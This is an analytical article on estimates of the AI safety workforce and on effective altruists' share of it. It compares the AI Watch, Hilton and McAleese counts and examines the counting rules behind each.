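# Estimates of the AI safety workforce and of effective altruists' share of it

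## What is counted, and who counts as an effective altruist

AI safety is the work of reducing the harm that artificial intelligence may do, especially the serious harm that may come from very advanced systems. Technical AI safety is research on how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend (alignment), understand what goes on inside it (interpretability), test it for dangerous abilities (evaluations) and keep it from failing on odd or hostile inputs (robustness). AI governance covers policy, strategy, legal work and advocacy, and appears in some counts as "non-technical AI safety". *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes only a handful of organisations and individuals doing serious research on catastrophic AI risk before 2017. It puts the full-time workforce at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

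Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's money and career. Its link with AI safety dates from its early years. According to *History of effective altruism*, staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 under another name, attended the first EA Summit in 2013, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew many effective altruists to the subject a year later. The sums were small at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of MIRI and of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. By then GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the foundation Good Ventures had created the Open Philanthropy Project. The field also had funding from outside EA. In 2015 Open Philanthropy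 added $1,186,000 to a research grant round for which Elon Musk was paying about $6 million. Two years later it gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the field's largest funder. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the early staff of Anthropic, the AI company that seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, came from the AI safety community and many came from effective altruism.

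### Why anyone wants the number

Most people who have tried to count this workforce did so because of an argument in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* about the value of one more worker. In this argument, the good that an extra person does is the product of three things: how much better the world would be with the problem solved, what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve, and how little effort already goes into it. The third factor, neglectedness, matters because returns diminish as early workers take the best opportunities and later ones work on what is left.

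80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of the workforce produces about the same amount of progress. If so, one more worker adds ten times as much in a field of 100 as in a field of 1,000. The framework's scoring table is also logarithmic. It gives 8 points to a problem with 100 full-time staff and 6 to a problem with 1,000, so a two-point difference represents a factor of ten.

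So the argument depends almost entirely on orders of magnitude. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised 80,000 Hours' estimate by a third. That increase amounts to a quarter of a point on the scale, and Hilton did not think it made much difference to anyone's decisions.

The argument has limits, some of which 80,000 Hours concedes. A small workforce is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons, such as placing little value on future generations, rather than because the problem is hopeless. Returns may also rise before they fall when an effort is very small. Crowding can be measured by spending as well as headcount, and where the two disagree, 80,000 Hours uses whichever shows more crowding.

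One commenter on the forum post *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* argued that government interest had made it hard to defend the claim that the field is neglected, and guessed that the British government's AI taskforce and related groups had hired a hundred people by themselves. Whether those hundred belong in the total depends on the counting rules. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

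### The choices behind a total

Official statisticians have faced the same difficulty in counting research staff generally, and the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) sets out rules for it. The manual separates headcount from full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one full-time job's worth of work, so two half-time researchers are two people but one FTE. FTEs suit the neglectedness argument, which is about effort. Headcount is the more natural measure of how many workers are effective altruists, since individuals hold beliefs and fill in surveys.

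Eurostat (2026), the European Union's statistical office, follows the manual in counting support staff who serve research directly, such as managers, administrators and clerks, and leaving out canteen, maintenance and security staff. Estimates of the AI safety workforce share no such rule. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) uses "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, typically research scientists, engineers and analysts. Hilton estimates support roles separately from the main figure, and leaves out people who are still training and engineers building systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose. In a comment on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton declined to count the time spent writing that article, and gave the operations team of an AI organisation as an ambiguous case.

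A bigger question is which harms are in scope. McAleese and Hilton count only work against existential risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. McAleese explicitly excludes AI bias and the safety of self-driving cars. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what makes a topic AI safety. They argue for counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They also suspect that many researchers would agree with this broad definition if asked, but would still treat bias research as marginal in practice. Survey respondents who tick "I work on AI safety" are therefore applying their own definitions, which may differ from the ones they would give if asked.

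*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much the count depends on whether ethics is included. It uses keywords and a language model to sort 6,442 papers from machine learning and language-processing conferences into 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics (fairness, accountability and the like) and 609 that mix the two. Counting all of them would more than double the total for safety alone. The safety keywords also cover much more than existential risk, so the difference between the narrowest and widest definitions is even larger.

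Finally, a count can cover only people at safety organisations or everyone who does safety work, wherever they work. The usual method, the organisational count, is to list the organisations, estimate the safety staff at each, and add up the estimates. McAleese used, in descending order of reliability, organisations' own staff pages, people who work there, the authorship of papers and posts, and LinkedIn's employee figures. The method is quick, and any reader who knows an organisation can correct its estimate. But it misses a computer scientist who spends half the week on alignment in an ordinary university department, and it may include employees of listed organisations who work on something else.

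An invented example shows how much an estimate depends on what is counted. The Harbour Institute lists ten people on its staff page. Four research catastrophic risks from advanced AI full time. Two more do the same work half time and teach elsewhere the rest of the week. Another two study bias in hiring software full time, and the last two manage the grants and the office full time.

| Rule | Who drops out at this step | Total |
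|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the staff page | Nobody | 10 people |
| Everyone, in FTEs | Half a job for each of the two half-time researchers | 9 FTEs |
| Researchers only, all AI harms, in FTEs | The two support staff | 7 FTEs |
| Researchers only, existential risk only, in FTEs | The two bias researchers | 5 FTEs |

All four totals are defensible. A LinkedIn search would give ten. Eurostat's rule gives nine, because the two managers serve the research directly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which concerns research, gives seven. McAleese or Hilton would probably count five. But each total depends on the counter having heard of the Harbour Institute. If it is part of a university and is named a centre for reliable computing, an organisational count could easily put it at zero.

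The counting rule changes the EA share as well as the total. Suppose three of the four full-time catastrophe researchers are effective altruists and nobody else at the institute is. Those three make up 30% of the people on the staff page and 60% of the narrowest FTE total.

### Four meanings of "the EA share"

The numerator also needs a definition, because people who talk about the effective-altruist share of AI safety may mean any of four things.

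The simplest criterion is EA identification, which means currently calling oneself an effective altruist. Surveys can ask about this directly, but people's answers depend partly on how the label might affect them. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are open effective altruists and others are "hiding in plain sight". This is a hostile opinion piece and can't support a numerical estimate, but if people do avoid the label, surveys that ask about identity will undercount effective altruists. Such surveys can also overcount them. One commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* reported meeting many "EA" safety workers who were worried about a near-term threat but did not accept cause neutrality, the principle of going wherever one can do the most good.

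EA entry means having come to AI safety through an EA group, course, event, adviser or text, whether or not the person now identifies as an effective altruist. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical study of the field, opens with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, decides on a career in AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. The study presents this path as close to a real one, which is believable, but the example doesn't show how many people took it. Entry can also be hard to classify, because somebody has to decide whether a technical training course is an "EA course" when an EA-linked funder pays for it.

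Critics of the field usually focus on social ties, such as friendships, conferences, forums and shared offices. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) summarises their complaint that close ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight) produced a uniform outlook and excluded outsiders' voices. It adds that the field has since broadened. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. People with these ties do not necessarily agree with effective altruism or have a background in it. Another commenter on the relationship post recalled someone at a big EA conference in London in 2023 who had done a safety fellowship but did not know the conference covered AI safety until someone suggested attending.

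The last meaning counts anyone paid by an EA-linked funder. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving, runs on a $36 million grant. By this definition, everyone on Redwood's payroll counts as an effective altruist, including any who dislike effective altruism, but a committed effective altruist on a safety team at Google does not. This is the easiest of the four meanings to check, since grants are often public, but it reveals the least about what anyone thinks.

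The same person can count as an effective altruist under some of these measures and not others. Lena, a hypothetical researcher, joined her university's EA group in 2019, took its reading course on AI risk and went on to a doctorate in interpretability. She now works at a nonprofit funded by a Coefficient Giving grant. She stopped going to EA events years ago, her friends are mostly from graduate school, and when asked whether she is an effective altruist, she says no. She counts under entry and pay, but not under identification or social ties. If an AI company hires her, she will stop counting under pay too, even if her views haven't changed. She will always count under entry, because it depends only on her past. For the same reason, the entry share of a field can stay high for years after people stop calling themselves effective altruists.

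### Who gets asked and who answers

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers, so anyone who wants to measure identification, entry or ties has to find some of them and ask. The list or channel used to find them is the sampling frame. A questionnaire sent through an EA forum and to people who attended EA conferences will reach a great many effective altruists. Sampling from the author lists of machine learning conferences would probably give a lower share, and would miss much of the governance side, whose work mostly appears elsewhere. A count by organisation also has a frame, which is its list of organisations. National statistical offices have the same problem despite far larger budgets. Eurostat reports that the frame for business research is constantly monitored, and that the main coverage problem in the other sectors is activity that is wrongly included, left out or counted twice.

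Even a survey sent to a complete list of safety workers would be open to response bias, which arises when some kinds of people are more likely to answer than others. For example, if 50 of the 100 people on the list were effective altruists, a survey from an EA organisation might get replies from 30 of them and only 10 of the others. Effective altruists would then make up 75% of respondents but only 50% of the list. Surveying 1,000 people with the same mix and response rates would still give 75%, and the larger sample would make the wrong figure look more reliable. Response bias could also lower the estimate if, for example, effective altruists received so many surveys that they stopped opening them.

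A surveyor can partly check whether the people who replied represent the whole list by comparing the two groups on whatever the list records, such as employer or job title. If half the people on the list work at companies but only a tenth of the replies come from them, company staff are underrepresented, and giving their replies more weight may partly correct for this. Staff pages do not record who is an effective altruist, so surveyors cannot directly check whether effective altruists are over- or underrepresented among the replies.

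## The AI Watch database and the 80,000 Hours estimates

The earliest numbers for the AI safety workforce were round guesses, several of which McAleese collected in 2022. The lowest, about 30 researchers in 2017, is a retrospective estimate from a 2022 Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. To rebut the idea that AI safety already had enough people, Todd estimated that the field had grown to about ten groups of about ten researchers each, or 100 in total. An article in Vox gave about 50 people for 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. For 2022, McAleese found a figure of 150 on the online forum LessWrong and one of 100 to 200 on the EA Forum. The second very probably comes from *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, which uses the same range to argue that the career path is extremely neglected.

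Gavin Leech's essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes an estimate made in 2017 itself, when 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. That fits Todd's 30, but it would also fit 90. If the field had 100 researchers in 2022, it grew by about 27% a year from a start of 30, but hardly at all from a start of 90.

Almost all these figures cover only full-time technical work. Todd's covers researchers at dedicated AI safety groups, who are probably much the same people. The figures exclude governance work and anyone who spent only a day or two a week on AI safety. Growth therefore can't be measured by comparing the figures of 30, 50 and 100 directly with 80,000 Hours' later figure of 300 for 2022, which includes governance. The technical part of that figure is about 200, the top of the EA Forum range for the same year.

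Spending gives a rough check on the Vox figure of 50 people. Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimates that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, which would be $1 million per person. Some of that money must have gone to governance, support staff, students and computing, but the amount still suggests that 50 was either a small part of the paid workforce or too low.

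McAleese's list also includes an estimate that 450 of about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety in 2021. That is 50% more people than 80,000 Hours found in the whole world a year later, so dividing the first figure by the second would give effective altruists an impossible 150% share of the field. The two figures can't both be right under one definition of "working on AI safety". Most likely, the 450 includes students, organisers and others whom a strict count of full-time workers leaves out.

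### AI Watch and the first figure of 300

The estimate of 300 was less of a guess, because it started from a list of names. AI Watch is a public website that tracks people, organisations and products in AI safety. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik. They and two other contributors supplied the data.

Rice acknowledges that the site has no firm criteria for inclusion. Rice looks for original public output on AI safety, such as an academic paper or a book, though a blog post, a Facebook post or a substantial comment on a post can be enough. Rice also considers whose names recur on Facebook and LessWrong, and who appears on the participant lists of relevant workshops. The site includes office managers at safety organisations, although Rice has doubts about this. It excludes funders because Naik keeps a separate site on donations.

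To list an organisation, Rice wants an explicit statement of interest in AI safety and, if possible, some safety work. If the organisation does other work too, as at a company trying to build human-level AI, Rice tries to list only the people who work on safety. If Rice can't tell them apart from their colleagues, Rice lists everyone.

This last rule makes the list too long, and so do missing dates. Start and end dates for jobs are hard to find, and Rice hasn't entered many of them, so somebody who left the field in 2019 can look like a current employee. Other gaps make the list too short. Rice says individual researchers, former staff and interns are the most likely to be missing, and most organisations leave interns off their team pages.

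How Rice finds people probably also affects what kinds of people are on the list. Rice can notice a regular LessWrong commenter much more easily than a professor who works on similar problems but publishes only in engineering journals. LessWrong and the safety workshops overlap heavily with effective altruism, so a survey that used AI Watch as its sampling frame would probably overestimate effective altruists' share of the workforce.

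Hilton used the database for the August 2022 version of the 80,000 Hours profile. For each organisation on AI Watch, Hilton estimated what proportion of the listed employees worked directly on existential risk from AI, and added up the results. The total was around 300 people, about two thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy and advocacy. Hilton was 90% confident that the true number was between around 100 and around 1,500.

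A commenter under McAleese's post had looked through AI Watch in 2022 and thought it very bad. The commenter could not find the organizations Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several well-known researchers were also missing, including John Wentworth, Mark Xu and Quintin Pope. The commenter found it strange that the most visible introductions to AI safety relied on this database. 80,000 Hours' profile and an official introduction to effective altruism both gave the figure of 300, but both drew on AI Watch, so their agreement did not confirm the figure.

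The four omitted organisations had 26 researchers between them by McAleese's figures. Including them would raise the estimate of 300 by less than a tenth, which is small compared with the range of 100 to 1,500. But these were only the gaps that one reader noticed. Three of the four organisations had opened in 2021 or 2022, which suggests that a list kept by a few volunteers and part-timers falls behind when the field is growing fastest. Rice and Naik have not abandoned the site. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, records a change to the AI Watch files on 30 January 2026, along with 138 unresolved requests and problems.

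Another reader asked Hilton how only 300 people could be working on AI when it had been near the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade. Hilton attributed the number partly to the strict definition and partly to a shortage of mentors, since the field had hardly existed ten years earlier and had few senior people. Hilton also thought the number was small because effective altruism was small. Outsiders neglected the subject so much that effective altruists were likely to have founded any organisation that started as an AI safety organisation, which made AI safety "a subset of EA rather than the other way round".

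Hilton's reply is better read as the impression of somebody who knew the field well than as a measurement. Taken literally, it would put the effective-altruist share of the field close to 100%, but Hilton's evidence is about who founded the organisations, and founders' beliefs are weak evidence of what later employees believe. The arithmetic is also loose. Hilton guessed that there were up to 10,000 engaged effective altruists, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and said that about 10% "of these people" worked full time on AI risk, but 300 is 15% to 30% of the smaller group and 3% of the larger one.

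### Hilton's three methods

In December 2022 Hilton raised the estimate from 300 to 400, and in January 2023 explained the change on the EA Forum. Hilton kept the strict definition but described it in more detail. It excluded work that might reduce AI risk indirectly, such as improving how institutions make decisions or lowering the chance of war between great powers. It also excluded building the effective altruism movement, which removes a group in which nearly everyone is an effective altruist, including people who organised student groups mainly to send more researchers into AI safety.

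Hilton then made three separate estimates, each in full-time equivalents.

- The starting point for one was AI Watch again. Hilton looked at how many staff and how many researchers the database listed for each organisation, both in total and for 2022 alone, and judged how many of them worked directly on existential risk. Using the 2022 entries helps with people who have left, provided that somebody has entered the dates.
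- Another adapted Leech's model, which adds relevant academic work to the staff of safety organisations. Hilton changed Leech's guesses about what proportion of computer science research was relevant, to fit the stricter definition, and added a similar guess for the rest of academia.
- The remaining estimate took McAleese's list of organisations and moved a few of them between categories so that the technical and governance figures would be comparable with the others.

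| Starting point | Technical FTEs, mean (90% range) | Governance FTEs, mean (90% range) | Sum of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 347 |
| Leech's model | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 680 |
| McAleese's list | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work it is the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267, or about 312, and for governance the cube root of 151 × 100 × 81, or about 107. The total is 419, which Hilton reported as "around 400", about three quarters of it technical. An ordinary average would have given about 460, because a single high figure, here the 580, raises it more.

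Hilton chose it on the assumption that each estimate follows a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Errors then multiply, so the true number is as likely to be twice the central guess as half of it. This suits a headcount, which can't be negative but could easily be several times larger than anyone supposed. With an ordinary bell curve centred on 400, a range that reached up to 1,000 would also reach down to minus 200.

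The same averaging gives a rough check on Hilton's final range. The geometric means of the three lower ends are about 101 for technical work and 45 for governance, and those of the upper ends are about 818 and 265. Adding the two kinds of work gives a range of roughly 150 to 1,080. Hilton's published 90% interval, 200 to 1,000, is slightly narrower, which is reasonable because an overestimate of one kind of work could partly cancel an underestimate of the other.

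If Hilton had treated the three estimates as independent measurements, the interval would have shrunk to about 230 to 760, or narrower. That would have been overconfident, because all three depend on one person's judgement of what counts as direct work and cover many of the same organisations.

In the table, AI Watch and McAleese's list lead to almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but this is a coincidence that makes the data look better than they are. The AI Watch figures have nearly twice as many people in governance as McAleese's and about a quarter fewer in technical research. Either one source is badly wrong about governance, or Hilton and McAleese drew the line between governance and technical research in different places.

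Leech's model is the outlier. Without it, the geometric means would be about 229 and 111, for a total of 340. Much of the difference between 300 and 400 therefore comes from counting university researchers who may never have worked for an AI safety organisation. Counting them also fits poorly with Hilton's remark, four months earlier, that the field was a subset of effective altruism. If there were 580 technical FTEs, hundreds of them would be academics whom the movement had probably never reached, and the effective-altruist share of the total would be much lower than the staff lists of safety organisations suggest.

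Hilton said that the move from 300 to 400 reflected an improved estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. The figures support this, since each estimate falls well inside the other's range and the two are only four months apart. The technical share rose from two thirds to three quarters. In round numbers, 200 technical and 100 governance workers became 300 and 100, so the whole increase was on the technical side, where Leech's academics were added. The more useful gain was in precision, as the top of the range went from fifteen times the bottom to five times.

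### Two days' work

Hilton spent about two days on the new estimate, after three or four hours on a rougher version that had given 300. In the post, Hilton gave three reasons for stopping there: the answer was already good enough for the decision it served, more work would not easily have reduced the large errors in the underlying data, and any estimate, however long it took, would still depend on judgements about who counts. Hilton meant the 90% range to include uncertainty about those judgements too. Like other Fermi estimates, this one combined several rough guesses, so it probably contained a number of mistakes, which Hilton hoped would roughly cancel out.

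This argument is convincing for the number's original purpose, which was to tell 80,000 Hours readers whether the problem was neglected. Any value between 200 and 1,000 leads to the same answer. The second reason is weaker, because someone with another week could have emailed the thirty or so largest organisations and asked how many people they employed on safety. That would have settled much of the disagreement about governance.

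The estimate is also less useful for questions Hilton was not asking. It can't show year-to-year growth, because the field could double and still be inside the range. It can't establish effective altruists' share of the field either. If a perfect survey had found exactly 180 effective altruists working on AI safety at the start of 2023, they would have been 45% of a field of 400, but 90% of one of 200 and 18% of one of 1,000.

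### Support staff

Hilton's 400 excludes people in what 80,000 Hours calls complementary roles, whom Hilton separately estimated at around 800. For each organisation in AI Watch with enough information about its researchers, Hilton compared the number of researchers in 2022 with the number of staff, then used the average ratio to estimate the number of support staff in the whole field. The mean was 770, with a 90% range of 2 to 2,357.

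The top of the range is more than a thousand times the bottom, so the true figure is close to unknown. The range is probably so wide because organisations differ so much in their mix of researchers and support staff. A research group of six may have no support staff, while a body that runs courses or grants may have few researchers. Hilton assumed that the ratio followed a normal distribution, and a wide normal distribution has a tail that extends towards zero, which would explain the implausibly low bottom of 2. The mean may also be too high, because AI Watch sometimes lists everybody at an organisation when Rice can't identify the safety staff, and the extra people look like support staff.

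The name "complementary roles" is partly misleading, because the calculation can only count people on the staff lists of AI safety organisations. It misses journalists and people who are "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), though Hilton gave both as examples of complementary roles in the profile.

Although the figure is flawed, it shows how much the total depends on whether support staff are counted. Including them would raise Hilton's total for early 2023 from about 400 to about 1,200. Many counts and news reports do not make clear whether they include support staff.

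### "A few thousand people"

80,000 Hours has replaced Hilton's profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), which focuses more narrowly on the danger that AI systems with goals of their own will seek power over people. Hilton's profile was mainly about this danger but, as Qureshi (2025) explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, not entirely.

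The workforce estimate, however, came to cover a broader group. Fenwick and Qureshi start from 80,000 Hours' estimate of 300 people for 2022 and a newer total of 1,100 from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese's update of the earlier count. They suspect that even 1,100 is too low, because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. They estimate that "a few thousand people" now work on major AI risks, and add that some of them do not focus on power-seeking AI. Qureshi repeated the figure, with the same explanation, in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (February 2026).

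Comparing 300 with 1,100 exaggerates the field's growth. The 300 is Hilton's first estimate from AI Watch, which Hilton had already replaced, and the 1,100 is McAleese's. McAleese's total for 2022 was about 400, so by a consistent method the field grew to a little under three times its size, rather than the nearly four times implied by the profile's figures.

Neither article gives a calculation for raising the estimate from 1,100 to a few thousand. The reason they offer is plausible, since a university laboratory, a government office or a security team at a technology company can work on catastrophic AI risk without having "AI safety" in its name. McAleese, replying to a reader of the 2025 count, admitted never having come across some of the organisations the reader listed. But a total of 3,000 would mean that almost 2,000 people were uncounted, more than McAleese found in the entire field,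 and 80,000 Hours does not say where they work.

Some of the difference may come from scope. Qureshi's figure is for people who focus on "the most important risks raised by AGI", meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all mental work. Qureshi's list of challenges includes small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and the treatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter. Hilton had put the last of these in a separate article, so researchers who study whether AI systems can suffer would count for Qureshi but not for Hilton. Someone who works on keeping AI from helping to make a pathogen could plausibly be in both totals, or in neither if counted as a biosecurity worker.

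It is also unclear whether 80,000 Hours includes support staff in its "a few thousand". It now refers only to "people", without giving a range, separating technical from governance work, or mentioning full-time equivalents. Hilton's figures imply about 1.8 support workers for every direct worker. Applying that ratio to McAleese's 1,100 gives a total of about 3,100, which fits "a few thousand" without adding any missing organisations. The ratio is very uncertain, and McAleese's total may already include some support staff, so this calculation shows only that the phrase could describe quite different workforces.

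The best independent support for the figure is an informal answer Todd gave to a newsletter reader, who asked whether anybody had analysed how many people worked on each type of AI risk. Todd said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, somebody with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions, but that nobody had published them. From knowing the organisations, Todd was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, worked on misalignment, the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. Todd thought many of the other risks had less attention. This is a well-informed opinion, though it comes from the same organisation. It is also slightly higher than Fenwick and Qureshi's estimate, since it puts thousands of people on misalignment alone, while theirs spreads them over every major AI risk.

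Both articles use comparisons to show that a few thousand is still a small number. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organisation has over 8,000. These figures include administrative staff. According to a footnote by Fenwick and Qureshi, the Nature Conservancy reports employing over 1,000 scientists, which would be the fairer comparison if "a few thousand" means people who work directly on AI risk. That comparison still supports the point, though less strongly, because the Conservancy is only one of a great many environmental organisations.

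On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, an increase from 400 people to 3,000 would lower AI risk's score by about one and three-quarter points, compared with a quarter of a point for the increase from 300 to 400. Part of the larger drop would come from a broader definition, not more workers.

A reader of Hilton's post asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the field to grow from 400 people to 500 or to 500,000, since the estimate alone didn't show how short of people the field was. McAleese replied more than two years later, in October 2025, that a few thousand FTEs seemed the minimum, judging by what it had taken to solve comparable problems in the past. The field was then well short of that by McAleese's count, though it might already have reached that number by 80,000 Hours' estimate.

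The field still has no figure that everybody uses. In spring 2026 a long review of hiring in AI safety described the 2023 estimate as the latest high-quality one, and called for a 2026 equivalent that would cover every type of institution and include advocates, operations staff and leaders as well as researchers. The review credits the 2023 estimate to Benjamin Todd but links to Hilton's post. It does not mention McAleese's estimate of 1,100 or 80,000 Hours' estimate of a few thousand. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships during 2026. If the field still had only 400 workers, those fellows would outnumber them by at least five to one.

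## Stephen McAleese's counts of 2022 and 2025

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, counted the field's workforce by organisation and arrived at about 400 FTEs in September 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Because one person made both counts, they are probably the best public data for measuring growth. However, the two lists have differences other than their dates.

### The 2022 count

McAleese gave each organisation a central estimate, a range meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true number, and a confidence rating. For DeepMind and OpenAI, McAleese also counted the different people listed as authors on safety publications, and estimated 20 technical researchers at each. Author lists include people who helped with one paper and then went back to other work, which may be why the ranges are so wide (5 to 60 for DeepMind and 5 to 50 for OpenAI).

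The 21 named technical groups add up to 197 FTEs, and another 80 are in a row called "Other". The first version instead included authors from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. A reader, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that four or five of that year's top authors already appeared in the table under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there over about six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. The row covers independent researchers, master's and doctoral students, and trainees in programmes such as SERI MATS (now MATS), which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Hilton's stricter definition would exclude the trainees. "Other" makes up 29% of the technical total and has the widest range in the table, 15 to 150.

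The technical total is 277, with a published range of 99 to 558. McAleese added up the lower bounds and upper bounds separately to get that range, which assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the range would shrink to roughly 200 to 375. The right width is probably between the two, because McAleese's own idea of who counts as a safety researcher affects every estimate. Neither range allows for organisations missing from the list, and McAleese warned that the true figure could be higher for that reason.

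Readers argued more about the non-technical table, which at first added up to 93. A commenter, Mauricio, thought about 55 was more accurate. McAleese had counted 15 FTEs at SERI and BERI, two initiatives concerned with existential risk, but Mauricio thought neither employed any full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese had also counted 10 at GoodAI, an AI company whose research roadmap did not mention policy. Mauricio thought that two Cambridge centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had only a few people on AI safety between them, and that the forecasting group Epoch had about 3 FTEs, not 10. These and similar cuts brought the total to 42. Adding 8 people at the think tank Rethink Priorities and perhaps 5 at Open Philanthropy raised it to 55.

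McAleese replied that Mauricio's estimate seemed better and removed 40 FTEs from the table, but also added 33: the people at Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy, 5 more each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 10 for governance researchers elsewhere. The total therefore fell only from 93 to 86.

McAleese and Mauricio still disagreed on two counts. Mauricio had heard that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept it at 10, having found a core group of about 5, another 20 to 30 people, and more than 20 publications that year, about half of them on AI governance. Mauricio also estimated that there were 4 researchers elsewhere, while McAleese counted 10. Accepting Mauricio's view on both, with CSET at 3, would lower the total from 86 to about 73. So 55 looks too low once the later additions are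 included, but McAleese's rounding of 86 up to 100 went in the wrong direction. The rounding also matters for measuring growth, because the headline figure of 400 combines 277 and 86, which add up to 363.

### The 2025 count

For the 2025 count, McAleese found organisations through ordinary web searches, data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that uses a language model to search the web and write up the results. McAleese then visited their websites. Each number was an "intuitive guess" based on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work.

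*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* originally reported 68 active technical organisations with 620 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489. McAleese later corrected these figures to 67 technical organisations with 604 FTEs and 49 non-technical ones with 500. Both versions round to 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in total.

| Organisation | 2022 FTEs | 2025 FTEs |
|---|---|---|
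| **Technical** | | |
| UK AI Security Institute (government) | Not yet founded | 50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| METR (tests AI models for dangerous abilities) | Not yet founded | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| Apart Research (runs research events and fellowships) | 4 | 30 |
| Goodfire (interpretability company) | Not yet founded | 29 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley) | 25 | 10 |
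| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 |
| Independents, students and others | 80 | No such row |
| **Non-technical** | | |
| European AI Office (government) | Not yet founded | 50 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 40 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| CSET | 10 | 20 |

The 2025 count has no ranges or confidence ratings. It also has no general row for independents, though Steven Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy each have their own row. If there were as many independents, students and trainees in 2025 as in 2022, their omission alone lowers the 2025 total by about 80.

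The 2025 list includes kinds of work that the 2022 list mostly left out. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has 20 FTEs. Apart Research, MATS, the Berkeley research centre Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and the fellowship organiser PIBBSS together have 83 FTEs in the technical table. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) describes all five as field-building organisations, which mainly develop other people's research careers. Counting only people doing research would exclude many of the 83.

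Half of the active technical organisations have five FTEs or fewer, while the six largest account for more than a third of the technical total. Miscounting one large organisation can therefore change the total more than leaving out several small ones. Four government bodies, in Britain, the United States and the European Union, account for 136 FTEs across the two tables, or about an eighth of the field. None was in the 2022 count.

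### Errors in the table

The clearest mistake was that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs and with 40. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for hackathon volunteers, but McAleese said it was an error, and the corrected table has a single row of 30. Merging the rows removed 20 FTEs, but the reported total for active technical organisations fell by only 16, from 620 to 604, because the original rows added up to 624. The corrected table has 69 rows, three of them for groups that had closed, so the number of active technical organisations should be 66, not 67. The printed non-technical table still has 45 rows and 489 FTEs, without the four organisations that McAleese added later.

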